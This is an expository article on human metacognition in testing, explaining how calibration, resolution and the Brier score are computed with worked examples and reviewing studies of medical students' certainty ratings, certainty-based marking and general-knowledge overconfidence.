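# How accurately people estimate their own chance of answering an exam question correctly

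## What does it mean to estimate one's own chance on a question, and how is the estimate scored?

People taking a test usually feel more certain of some answers than others. Psychologists have studied these feelings for more than a century and treat them as a form of metacognition, the judging and steering of one's own thinking and knowledge. Henmon, an early investigator, concluded that confidence and accuracy generally go together but that confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote that summary and add that more recent research largely supports it.

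The success probability is the chance that a given person answers a given question correctly. Exams are convenient for studying how well students estimate it, because every answer is right or wrong and a researcher can compare the estimate with the result. These estimates matter in practice because students who think they know the material stop studying it, and students who lose marks for wrong answers have to decide which questions to leave blank. They also matter for theory, because some accounts of test-taking, voting, study choice and rational belief assume that people know their own success probability.

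### The moments at which a student can be asked

Suppose a biology exam asks for the process by which a plant cell makes glucose. A student can make judgments about this question at different times, and *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gives each judgment its own name. Before studying, the student can make an ease-of-learning judgment, which is a guess at how hard the answer will be to learn. After studying the topic, a student who can recall the answer can make a judgment of learning, which is a forecast of whether it will still come to mind on exam day. A student who can't recall the answer may still have a feeling of knowing, a sense that it is in memory and will come to mind later. After writing "photosynthesis", the student can judge how likely that answer is to be right.

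An estimate made before answering is a prediction, even if the student makes it in the exam hall on first reading the question. People can make that kind of prediction surprisingly fast, and Nelson and Narens compare it to a quiz-show contestant buzzing before recalling the answer. An estimate made after choosing an answer is a confidence judgment. Judgments made at different times do not measure a single ability. Ease-of-learning judgments, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, and they draw on different information. For example, a student making a prediction during revision has to allow for forgetting, while a confidence judgment concerns an answer the student has already chosen.

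A whole-test estimate is a person's estimate of their total score, made before or after the test. It often disagrees with the average of the same person's question-by-question estimates. Bol and Hacker (2012), in *Calibration Research*, describe a student who expects to get 85% of the items right and does, but who gave high confidence to items answered wrongly and low confidence to others. The student's total estimate is accurate, but they still have little idea which answers to check. Fleming and Lau add that a researcher with only one overall rating per person cannot tell whether someone is reluctant to give themselves a low mark or actually fails to notice their mistakes.

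These judgments matter because people use them to decide how to study. Nelson and Narens distinguish monitoring, in which a person takes in information about their own learning or memory, from control, in which they start, continue or stop a mental activity. A student preparing for an exam sets a target level of mastery, judges how well they have learned each item, and moves on when the judgment reaches the target. If the judgment is too high, the student moves on too soon. Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure they would get it completely right on the coming test, but the students then recalled 49% of the items. They had only one study period per item, so the shortfall may be smaller over weeks of revision.

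Nelson and Narens also explain what kind of evidence a self-estimate is. Researchers on metacognition study introspection the way a student of optics studies a telescope, to find out where it distorts, rather than looking through it as an astronomer does. When a person reports 90% confidence, researchers treat the report as behaviour and compare it with what the person gets right, without assuming that it accurately describes the person's memory.

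### Scoring ten answers

A single answer can't show that a stated chance of 90% is wrong, because a student with exactly that chance still misses about one such question in ten. Researchers therefore score estimates over many questions, and they have several ways of doing so.

Ruth answers ten questions. She says she is 90% sure of each of five answers, and she gets four of them right. She says she is 60% sure of each of the other five, and she gets two right. Her average stated probability is 75%, and her share correct is 60%. Her bias is the difference, +0.15. A positive bias is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence.

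Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and the share of right answers at each stated level. Where Ruth said 90% she was right 80% of the time, and where she said 60% she was right 40% of the time. The usual calibration term squares each gap and averages the squares, weighting each level by the number of answers in it:

C = (1/N) Σ nⱼ (fⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here N is the number of answers, nⱼ is the number at level j, fⱼ is the stated probability at that level, and cⱼ is the share of those answers that were correct. Ruth's term is half of 0.01 plus half of 0.04, or 0.025, where zero would be perfect. A calibration curve graphs the same comparison, with stated probability along the bottom and the share correct up the side. A perfectly calibrated person's points fall on the diagonal.

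Bias can be zero while calibration is poor, because overconfidence at one level cancels underconfidence at another. A student who says 80% on five questions and 40% on another five, and gets three right in each set, has no bias but a calibration term of 0.04. Something similar happens in real data. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, had 63 student nurses and 34 experienced nurses judge whether each of 25 simulated patients was at risk and state their confidence in each judgment. The students were underconfident by about 1 percentage point and the experienced nurses overconfident by 6.6, yet the median calibration term was 0.048 in both groups.

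Resolution is how well the estimates separate questions answered correctly from questions answered wrongly. Its formula compares the share correct at each level with the overall share correct, c̄:

R = (1/N) Σ nⱼ (cⱼ − c̄)²

Ruth's 80% and 40% each lie 0.2 from her overall 60%, so her resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. Higher resolution is better. The highest she could have reached is c̄(1 − c̄), or 0.24, by giving one estimate for all her right answers and a different one for all her wrong answers. Because this maximum depends on the share correct, Yang and colleagues divide resolution by it before comparing people, which gives Ruth 0.17. The nurses' medians were a little higher, just under 0.20.

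Terminology varies across the original papers. Educational psychologists often use "calibration" for any match between a person's estimate and their score, even if only the totals match. Some authors call this "absolute accuracy" and call resolution "relative accuracy".

### One number for the whole, and why honesty pays

The Brier score summarizes the accuracy of all the estimates in a single number. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau devised it for probabilistic weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), and it applies to exam answers without change. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score is the squared difference between that value and the stated probability, averaged over all the questions, so lower scores are better. Ruth's four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, and her one wrong answer at 90% adds 0.81.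 Her two right answers at 60% add 0.16 each, and her three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25 and the average is 0.225.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that this average splits into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is c̄(1 − c̄), the variance of the results, and depends only on how many questions the person got right. Ruth's score is again 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.04 = 0.225. If she kept her two groups of answers but changed her estimates for them to 80% and 40%, the calibration term would be zero and her score would be 0.20.

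Daniel gives the same answers as Ruth and gets the same six right, but he says 60% every time. He is perfectly calibrated and has no bias. He also has no resolution, because he gives every answer the same estimate, and his Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than Ruth's. Anyone who knows their usual mark can be calibrated in this way without knowing anything about the question in front of them, so good calibration alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

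In a contrasting example from Fleming and Lau, a test-taker, here called Ines, also gets 60% right but says 90% on every correct answer and 80% on every error. Her ratings separate correct answers from errors perfectly, but she is badly overconfident. Fleming and Lau's formula for resolution uses only the share of correct answers at each confidence rating, and hers are already 100% and zero. Spreading her ratings more widely therefore could not raise her resolution, although Fleming and Lau say it would. It could improve her calibration, which is so poor that her Brier score is worse than Daniel's.

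| | Ruth | Daniel | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.15 | 0 | +0.26 |
| Calibration term (0 is best) | 0.025 | 0 | 0.262 |
| Resolution (0.24 is best here) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.262 |
| Gamma | 0.71 | undefined | 1 |
| ROC area | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Brier score has another property, which matters as soon as a teacher attaches marks or money to it. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person gets the best expected score by stating their true probability. If the true chance is q and the person states p, the expected score is

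q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and this is smallest when p equals q. On a question where Daniel's real chance is 60%, he can expect 0.24 if he says so and 0.33 if he says 90%. Plenty of natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose that the teacher charged the plain difference without squaring it. Daniel would then expect to lose 0.48 by being honest and only 0.40 by claiming certainty, so he would do well to exaggerate. Murphy's split is not peculiar to the Brier score either: *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores also divide into a part for calibration and a part for resolution. Certainty-based marking, in which a student's marks depend on stated confidence, is an application of the same idea to real exams.

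### Measures that use only the order

Memory researchers have more often used the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which depends only on the order of the stated numbers, not their size. Pairing each of Ruth's six right answers with each of her four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Her confidence was higher for the right answer in 12 pairs, higher for the wrong answer in 2, and equal in 10. Gamma leaves out the ties, so hers is (12 − 2)/(12 + 2) = 0.71. Daniel's pairs are all ties, so his gamma is undefined.

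The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from signal detection, uses the same pairs but counts each level pair as half, which gives (12 + 5)/24, also 0.71. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination. The curve is drawn by moving a cut-off down the confidence scale and plotting, at each step, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. With the cut-off at 90%, Ruth has four of her six right answers and one of her four wrong ones above it.

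Gamma and the ROC area would be the same if Ruth had said 62% and 60% instead of 90% and 60%. Unlike Murphy's resolution, though, they do reflect whether higher estimates go with right or wrong answers. Yang and colleagues give the example of a person who always estimates 100% when wrong and 0% when right. That person has perfect resolution, but a gamma of −1 and an ROC area of zero.

Gamma shifts with a person's general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings, so two groups can differ in gamma when they differ only in that tendency. The ROC area also shifts with this tendency in practice, although Fleming and Lau prefer it because in theory it does not. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded three large sets of confidence ratings to imitate people who give lower or higher ratings. Imitating higher ratings lowered gamma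 by about 0.6 standard deviations and raised the ROC area by about 0.5. Both measures also rise as the task gets easier, by more than two standard deviations in Rahnev's comparisons. A class may therefore look more self-aware on one exam than on another only because the first exam was easier.

Meta-d′ is meant to address that last problem. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a person tells the two possible answers apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the person's actual confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of efficiency. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence draws on all the information that went into the answer, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost. Rahnev found that the ratio removes most of the dependence on difficulty, with a slight overcorrection, but meta-d′ alone does not. The method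 assumes a choice between two options and needs many answers, so it suits laboratory tasks better than a thirty-question exam with four options per question.

### Few questions, vague words and bent scales

Ten questions can illustrate the measures, but they are far too few to assess how well anyone estimates their chances. If Ruth had missed one more of the questions she marked 90%, her bias would have been +0.25, her calibration term 0.065, her resolution 0.01 and her gamma 0.38. Her actual results don't show that she is overconfident either, because a student whose true chances were 90% and 60% would get six or fewer right about one time in five. Luck alone would also give that student an average calibration term of about 0.033 over ten questions, which is higher than Ruth's.

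Rahnev's figures suggest how many answers a reliable score needs. He compared each person's scores on odd- and even-numbered trials, using 17 measures of how well confidence tracks correctness. The average correlation was 0.42 with 50 trials, 0.86 with 100 and 0.95 with 200. Scores from different days agreed much less. Even with 400 trials, the meta-d′ ratio had a reliability of only 0.42, while the reliability of people's average confidence stayed above 0.86 however few trials he used. The tasks were two-choice laboratory judgments, so the exact numbers may not hold for exams. Still, they suggest that a person's general level of confidence can be a fairly stable trait, but that rankings of how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones are doubtful without a lot of data. Calibration curves are also unreliable at confidence levels people rarely use. Yang and colleagues left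 all ratings below 50% off theirs because the few points there would have distorted the curve.

Many surveys ask people to rate their confidence in words, such as "somewhat confident" or "very confident". Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, explain that nobody can check such replies for calibration because "somewhat confident" doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers. If a student is "fairly sure" of ten answers and gets seven right, the student may have been overconfident, underconfident or exactly right, depending on what the phrase meant. A researcher can still test whether more confident replies go with more right answers. If "fairly sure" answers are right more often than "not sure" ones, the student has some resolution, which gamma and the ROC area can measure from verbal replies.

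Numbers solve that problem but create a smaller one, because people may not use the scale evenly. With two-option questions, researchers often offer a scale from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, argue that many people feel little difference between 50%, 60% and 70%, and so state higher percentages than their feeling of confidence warrants. In their model, the odds a person feels are the stated odds raised to a power k, where k is 1 for somebody who uses the scale evenly. If k is 0.5, a person who states 90% (odds of nine to one) feels odds of only three to one, or 75%. Even if that feeling is perfectly accurate, the person will appear overconfident by 15 percentage points. Among 213 people from the Swedish population, those who were better with numbers had straighter calibration curves and no overconfidence.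 The model predicts this, but the result is a correlation, and people who are good with numbers may differ from others in ways that also affect calibration.

### Paying for honest answers

Economists tend to distrust unpaid estimates, so they have designed payments that should reward honest ones most. A common design is the matching-probabilities method. The person states a chance p of succeeding, and a computer draws a number x uniformly between 0 and 1. If x is no higher than p, the person wins the prize only by succeeding. If x is higher, the person wins the prize with chance x, whatever the performance. A person who believes the chance of success is q expects to win with probability pq + (1 − p²)/2. This is highest when p equals q, so someone who cares only about money should state q.

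The argument fails if people would rather win through their own ability than by luck. If a prize won by one's own performance is worth an extra fraction k, the best report is q(1 + k), which is too high, and an experimenter will read the excess as overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, set out to measure this excess. They recruited 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich. Each student first tried to reproduce ten briefly flashed strings of digits and learned the result, then saw three sample items from a logic quiz and stated the chance of finishing in the top half on it. The prize was a lottery ticket with a 30% chance of €20. For about half of the students, the alternative to betting on the quiz was the usual random draw. For the rest, the alternative also depended on their own skill, because it required success in a randomly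 chosen round of the digit task, and the experimenters adjusted the ticket to keep the odds equivalent. These students would be betting on themselves either way, so a preference for doing so gave them no reason to inflate their reports.

The adjustment cannot work for people who did very badly on the digits, and the analysis leaves out 74 of them. Among the other 536, the average stated chance of a top-half finish was 64.2% under the usual method and 54.5% under the new one, so the usual method led students to report beliefs about 18% higher than the ones they held. A group of well-calibrated people should average 50%, so the usual method made the students look overconfident by 14.2 points. When the alternative was also a bet on oneself, 9.7 of those points, or 68%, disappeared.

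These large effects concern a person's rank among others, and the same team found much smaller effects for single questions. After the main task, the students looked at five multiple-choice questions for 15 seconds each and estimated their chance of answering correctly if they later had 45 seconds. Their estimates averaged 54.2% under the usual method and 51.5% under the new one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They got 42.9% right, so changing the payment reduced their overconfidence only from about 11 percentage points to about 9. Benoît and colleagues say the students may have been tired by then. Even so, it would be wrong to apply the 68% to studies of question-by-question confidence.

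A second experiment, with 196 students, also leaves the interpretation partly open. Some students bet on finishing in the top half, some on finishing in the bottom half, and some faced a mixture. The average implied chance of a top-half finish was between 66% and 68% in all three groups. Benoît and colleagues infer that people dislike being paid for failure about as much as they like being paid for success. They acknowledge that this result alone would fit equally well if people had no such preferences, and they rely on the first experiment to decide between the two readings.

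An audience can also affect what people report. Benoît and colleagues cite an experiment by Ewers and Zimmermann in which people rated their own quiz performance more highly when they had to say the rating aloud in front of others as well as type it. Complicated payment rules can also make reports less truthful. The binarised scoring rule turns a person's score under a proper rule into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so that honesty should be best whatever the person's attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that participants who were told about these incentives reported less truthfully than those who were not, and that their reports drifted towards the middle of the scale. Those participants were reporting known, objective chances, not beliefs about themselves. If the same drift occurs with self-estimates,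 a student who feels 90% sure will report a lower number and appear less confident than they are.

In *Betting on Own Knowledge* (2009), Pavlo Blavatskyy had participants choose between bets instead of stating a number. They answered a set of general-knowledge questions and then chose how to be paid. They could have one of their answers drawn at random and collect the money if it was right, take a lottery for the same sum, or say they were indifferent. The lottery's chance of paying equalled the share of questions the person had answered correctly. Someone who judged that share accurately had no monetary reason to prefer either option. An overconfident person should have bet on the answers, and an underconfident one should have taken the lottery. Participants tended to choose the lottery.

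A wish to bet on oneself cannot explain that result, since it would have pushed people the other way. A dislike of unknown odds might, because the lottery had a stated chance and the quiz did not, though Blavatskyy found no link between participants' choices and their attitudes to risk or ambiguity. The choice shows the direction of the error but not its size. It also concerns a person's average success over the set of questions, so it cannot show whether anyone knew which of their answers were correct. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that every reasonable way of asking will show overconfidence.

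## After answering, how well do people know whether they were right?

Much of the evidence about single exam answers comes from medical schools. Doctors constantly have to decide whether to act on what they think they know or look it up first. Several schools have tried to assess that skill by asking students, after each test answer, how certain they are.

### Certainty ratings at Otago

Medical students at the University of Otago in New Zealand sit a progress test twice a year from their second year to their fifth. Each test has 150 multiple-choice questions with 5 to 16 options each, and after each answer the student chooses one of four levels of certainty. *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty* (Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson, 2020) analysed the four tests that 737 students from three year groups sat in 2015 and 2016.

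The certainty levels describe what the student would do with a real patient. "No certainty" means the answer is effectively a guess. At low certainty the student would need help to form an answer, and at moderate certainty they would want somebody to confirm it. At high certainty they would go ahead without checking. The table gives the share of answers that were right at each level in the youngest and oldest groups.

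| Certainty | Youngest, 2015 (year 2) | Youngest, 2016 (year 3) | Oldest, 2015 (year 4) | Oldest, 2016 (year 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 28.4% | 37.1% | 40.1% |
| Low | 30.8% | 33.1% | 42.4% | 45.0% |
| Moderate | 58.7% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 68.7% |
| High | 78.7% | 82.0% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| All answers | 37.5% | 42.2% | 55.5% | 61.1% |

The share correct rises with each level of certainty in every column, and across all three groups 84.2% of the high-certainty answers were right. It rises by only 4 or 5 percentage points from no certainty to low certainty, but by at least 23 from low to moderate. Students could tell partial knowledge from very little, but they hardly distinguished very little knowledge from none.

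Students also did better than chance on answers they rated at no certainty. These answers were right 27% to 40% of the time, while blind guessing is right 20% of the time with five options and less often with more. Students may have half-remembered enough of the material to rule out some options even when they felt they knew nothing.

High certainty was a fairly good sign that an answer was right, but lower certainty was a poor sign of a wrong answer, because students were often right without being highly certain. The youngest group gave high certainty to only 18% of their right answers in 2015, and the oldest group to 34% of theirs in 2016. The published counts give an area under the ROC curve of about 0.66 for the youngest group in 2015 and 0.71 for the oldest in 2016, where 0.5 would mean no discrimination. These figures slightly overstate students' self-knowledge because they pool everyone's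 answers, so they partly reflect strong students being right more often and also choosing higher certainty levels.

Tweed and colleagues also assessed students individually. They counted a student's self-monitoring on a test as adequate if the share of correct answers rose with certainty by a statistically significant amount, and if the share correct at high certainty was not significantly below the figure for all students combined. Of the 2,948 individual test results, 87.3% met both criteria and another 5.7% met only the first. The remaining results, about 7%, showed no statistically significant rise.

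The criterion for high-certainty answers is lenient towards anyone who rarely claims high certainty. In 2015, the youngest students claimed it about 13 times per test. A student with 13 such answers could get four wrong, and so only 69% right, without falling significantly below 84%. Still, the results were fairly stable. About 71% of the students met both criteria on all four tests, and only 2.4% failed on all four. After each test, the students learned what percentage of their answers were correct at each level of certainty. Even so, the proportion whose self-monitoring improved over the two years (7.2%) was not reliably larger than the proportion whose self-monitoring declined (5.6%).

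Two features of the design limit these results. First, students rated their certainty in words, so nobody can compute a bias from the ratings. Tweed and colleagues chose words because clinicians ask themselves whether they need to check something and seldom think in percentages. But the same label went with different chances of success, from about 59% at moderate certainty in the youngest group to 69% in the oldest. Second, students had two weeks to take each test in their own time, and the result did not affect whether they passed the year. Anyone who looked up an answer could honestly report high certainty in it, which would make self-knowledge look better than it was.

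In an earlier study at the same university, *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information*, Tweed, Stein and colleagues (2017) analysed exams that counted, taken by 330 fifth-year students between 2011 and 2014. Each student had 40 minutes for 20 clinical questions with ten options, the last of which was to admit not knowing and ask someone. Based on the counts, 46% of answers were right at low certainty, 58% at moderate and 74% at high. High certainty meant being certain on the basis of detailed knowledge.

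The students had reason to be careful, because giving more than two seriously unsafe answers with high certainty meant failing the exam, whatever the total score, though nobody failed that way. The drop from 84% to 74% right at high certainty cannot be attributed to exam conditions alone, since the questions, students and wording also differed. Among the 20 students who scored below 8 out of 20, the differences between certainty levels were too small to be reliable, but the group was very small.

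### Marks that depend on certainty

University College London (UCL) made students' certainty about their answers part of their mark. *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, by the physiologist Gardner-Medwin, described the scheme, now known as certainty-based marking. Students give each answer a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3, and a right answer earns that many marks. A wrong answer earns 0 at level 1, loses 2 marks at level 2 and loses 6 at level 3.

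These marks determine when each level is worth choosing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected marks are:

- Level 1: p
- Level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- Level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Level 2 has a higher expected score than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, or p > 2/3. Level 3 has a higher expected score than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, or p > 0.8.

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
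|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 |

The scheme is therefore a proper scoring rule, though a coarse one with only three levels. It also avoids the problem with verbal ratings. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide to the version built into the online learning platform Moodle, tells students to choose level 3 when their chance of being right is above 80%, because level 3 then gives the highest expected mark.

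Gardner-Medwin's early data came from medical students practising voluntarily before exams. They answered true/false physiology questions on a computer that told them at once whether each answer was right. In the 107 sessions that used the scheme, 56% of answers were right at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure is within the range for which that level is the best choice. Men used level 3 much more often than women (58% of answers against 31%), but they also knew more, and both were right about equally often when they used it. The student was clearly overconfident at level 3 in four sessions, and Gardner-Medwin found no session with significant underconfidence.

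*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) reported on 17 exams that counted towards the degree. Each had 250 to 300 true/false questions and was taken by more than 300 first- or second-year medical students, for a total of over 5,000 papers. The students had practised with the marking scheme and received detailed feedback. At each certainty level, most students' share of correct answers was in the right range.

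To see what the others had lost, Gardner-Medwin re-marked their papers as if they had used the confidence level that best fitted their results. Correcting for overconfidence raised the score by more than 2% on 3.1% of papers, and correcting for underconfidence did so on 18%. Losses of this size were thus uncommon and usually came from underconfidence. The method probably overstates both figures a little, because it picks the best level after the results are known and so counts some bad luck as bad judgment.

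However, students who choose too low a level may not be underconfident. The marking rule rewards honesty only for students who want the highest average mark. A student who dreads losing 6 marks may choose level 2 for an answer they think is 90% likely to be right, and will then appear underconfident.

The exams also contain evidence that students' certainty tracks their knowledge. Gardner-Medwin compared each student's scores on odd- and even-numbered questions. The number of right answers on one half of an exam correlated 0.814 with the number on the other half. The certainty-based score on one half correlated 0.829 with the number of right answers on the other. For the bottom third of each class, using the certainty-based score raised the correlation from 0.428 to 0.460. These gains are small but statistically reliable. A habit of sounding confident should not have produced them, because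 it could make two certainty-based scores agree with each other but would not help predict how many questions a student gets right.

Small changes to the marking scheme can change what a stated confidence level means. *Knowledge self-monitoring, efficiency, and determinants of self-confidence statement in multiple choice questions* (Tabibzadeh, Mullaert and colleagues, 2020) studied 842 medical students in Paris, who gave 106,806 responses across 12 tests. They rated themselves very confident, moderately confident or not confident. Most questions allowed several correct options, and students had to get all five options right to earn full marks. When students in the top fifth said they were very confident, they earned full marks 80% of the time, compared with 44% for the bottom fifth. Overall, students overestimated their knowledge on 30.5% of questions and underestimated it on 12.8%.

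The Paris bonuses encouraged bold claims, which may be why this result looks like the opposite of the London one. On a question with several correct options, "very confident" earned 0.2 marks more than "moderately confident" if the answer got full marks and 0.2 less if it did not, so it was the better choice of the two whenever the chance of full marks was above one half. At UCL, the top level is the best choice only above 80%. The Paris school also recorded whichever total was higher, with or without the bonuses and penalties, so exaggeration could never pull a student below their ordinary mark. Tabibzadeh and colleagues also counted a "very confident" answer with a single mistake among the five options as an overestimate. "Very confident" answers that earned nothing made up only 4% of the total. The gap between the top and bottom fifths is harder to explain by the scoring, because 44% is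 below even the Paris threshold of one half.

### Answering now or later

Students can also show doubt about a question by putting it off. In *Influences on medical students’ self‐regulated learning after test completion*, Agrawal, Norman and Eva (2012) gave 67 medical students a multiple-choice test on a computer and told them to answer only the questions they felt confident about. The students then went back and answered the rest as best they could. They got 71% of the questions they answered on the first pass right, and 40% of the ones they had put off. Their average confidence rating was 70 for right answers and 46 for wrong ones.

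Students choose whether to attempt or defer a question before committing to an answer, so the choice is partly a prediction. The confidence ratings concern answers already given, and they support the same conclusion. Afterwards, the students could look through the questions with the correct answers marked. They spent about twice as long on those they had got wrong (8.3 seconds against 4.0), and they paid particular attention to questions where the result contradicted their decision to attempt or defer. This suggests the decisions reflected real expectations, but they were only a rough guide to which answers were right. Nearly three in ten of the attempted answers were wrong, and a student who left the deferred questions blank would have given up many marks.

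Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a 2026 survey of hospital doctors in training. Anaesthesiology residents answered 13 questions online and indicated whether they were confident in each answer. They were right on 90.8% of the answers they were confident in, compared with 63.3% of the others. Even so, about half of the residents were confident in at least one wrong answer.

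The survey also reports underconfidence of 16.7 percentage points, which deserves less weight. That figure is how far the share of questions answered confidently fell below the share answered correctly, so it treats every answer without a claim of confidence as if the resident had put its chance of being right at zero. Someone who claims confidence only when at least 90% sure will also get many of the remaining answers right, and so would appear underconfident even if they knew their own chances perfectly.

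In *Peer-Assisted Learning Improves Confidence and Educational Outcomes* (2025), 31 students rated their confidence on 80 quiz questions. The average confidence in a question correlated strongly (0.715) with the proportion of students who got it right, so students as a group felt less sure of the questions that were hard for the group. This doesn't show that individual students knew whether their own answers were right, because a student could contribute to the correlation just by noticing that a question looks difficult.

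### The general-knowledge experiments

The best-known findings on confidence are less favourable. From the 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran experiments in which people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and then stated the probability that their choice was right, from 50% to 100%. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people were typically right about 60% of the time when they said 70%, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. Answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time, even though people were willing to risk money on them.

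On a calibration curve, these points rise from left to right but lie below the diagonal, and the gap is wider at 90% confidence than at 70%. People had some idea which answers were right, but they were too confident.

*The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1981) reports that 66 of 71 participants were overconfident. The participants, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, each answered 200 questions, such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. On average they put their chance of being right at about 74% and got about 64% right. Only six met the researchers' standard for being "pretty well calibrated". Over 200 questions, luck typically shifts a person's share correct by only about 3 percentage points, so it cannot account for an average gap of 10. The people who claimed certainty most often also tended to be wrong more often when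 they did so.

To test whether participants had misunderstood the scale, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave about half of them three pages of instructions. These compared a good judge to an accurate thermometer and worked through the results of one well-calibrated and one badly calibrated person. The other participants got only the usual short explanation. The longer instructions made no detectable difference to confidence, calibration or accuracy.

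*Do opinion leaders know more?* (2026) found a similar tendency in a larger survey, in which 2,022 people judged nine factual statements about agriculture and gave their confidence in each judgment. It classed 51.7% of them as overconfident by more than 5 percentage points and about 29% as underconfident by more than 5. With only nine statements each, even a perfectly calibrated person could land in either group by luck, but the excess of overconfident people still suggests that the group as a whole leaned towards overconfidence.

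### Why the exams and the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the most confident answers are compared directly. In Oregon, answers rated at 100% were right 84% of the time for men and 81% for women. In the UCL practice sessions, answers at level 3 were right 83% of the time. At Otago, high-certainty answers in the progress tests were right 84% of the time. The questions differed too much for a strict comparison, but people who were sure seem to have been right about equally often in all three places. The Oregon volunteers count as overconfident because they had claimed 100%, while the UCL students count as well calibrated because level 3 means only that the chance is above 80%.

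Under certainty-based marking, the errors that laboratory volunteers typically make also lose few marks. Suppose a student feels 90% sure of an answer that has a 75% chance of being right, as in the classic results. The student will choose level 3 and can expect 0.75 marks, compared with 1 mark at level 2. If the student feels certain and the real chance is 80%, the error loses nothing, because levels 2 and 3 have the same expected mark at that point. The UCL students could therefore have shown a fair amount of ordinary overconfidence without much effect on their marks. That helps to explain why so few papers needed a large correction for overconfidence, but not why so many more needed one for underconfidence.

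Difficulty probably explains part of that. People are generally less overconfident on easier questions (the hard-easy effect), and the average UCL exam score corresponds to about 77% of questions right, compared with 64% in the Oregon experiment.

How well people know whether they were right depends on the kind of question as well as its difficulty. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. In the first two of the four studies in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people who got such puzzles wrong were as confident as people who got general-knowledge questions right. Participants could still tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some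 extent, but less well than on general knowledge. The same class could therefore seem much worse at judging its own answers on a maths exam full of such puzzles than on an exam about facts it had revised.

It is also unclear how far a person's results on trivia would apply to an exam. Dentakos (2019), in *Do You Know What You Don’t Know?*, gave the same people questions on general knowledge, financial calculation and probability. People who were well calibrated on one task tended to be well calibrated on the others, but resolution on one task did not predict resolution on another. This may be because telling right answers from wrong ones depends on knowing the subject. But Rahnev's comparisons showed that resolution is hard to measure reliably for one person, and a noisy measure would give weak correlations between tasks even if the underlying skill were general.

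Practice may explain the difference, since the London students had plenty of it and the Oregon volunteers had none. The evidence that it helps is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training improved calibration, but the improvement carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. About a third of their participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. In *Students’ confidence in mathematics*, Foster reports that regular confidence ratings had not yet improved pupils' calibration, and suggests that training for teachers may be critical. Marking could matter too. In *Methods of self-assessment of confidence for secondary school maths students*, Sewell (2023) shows that stating their true confidence is not pupils' best strategy under a scoring method Foster has used, so practising with such a method may not teach them to report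 what they believe.

The effect of stakes is the hardest to isolate. At UCL, underconfidence was absent in practice sessions but fairly common in exams, as expected if fear of losing marks made students cautious. But the exam students had also had more practice, and Gardner-Medwin measured miscalibration differently in the two settings. At Otago, high-certainty answers were right less often in the exam that counted than in the progress tests that did not. No study here gave the same students the same questions with and without stakes, so the size and even the direction of the effect remain uncertain.

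## Before answering, how well can people predict what they will get right?

Students with limited time to revise for an exam have to predict which topics they can skip. In a 2015 study, Beth Lindsey and Megan Nagel compared students' predictions about which questions they could answer with what they then got right, in introductory physics and chemistry classes. The overall scores followed the Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate their results the most. But students of all abilities had difficulty telling which individual questions they could answer.

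A strong student's accurate overall prediction may therefore show only that the student knows their usual mark.

### Knowledge surveys

Lindsey and Nagel use a knowledge survey. The usual version, according to SERC's *What are Knowledge Surveys?*, is a list of questions covering a whole course, sometimes as many as 200. Students say whether they could answer each question and how confident they are, without answering it, so even a long survey is fairly quick to complete.

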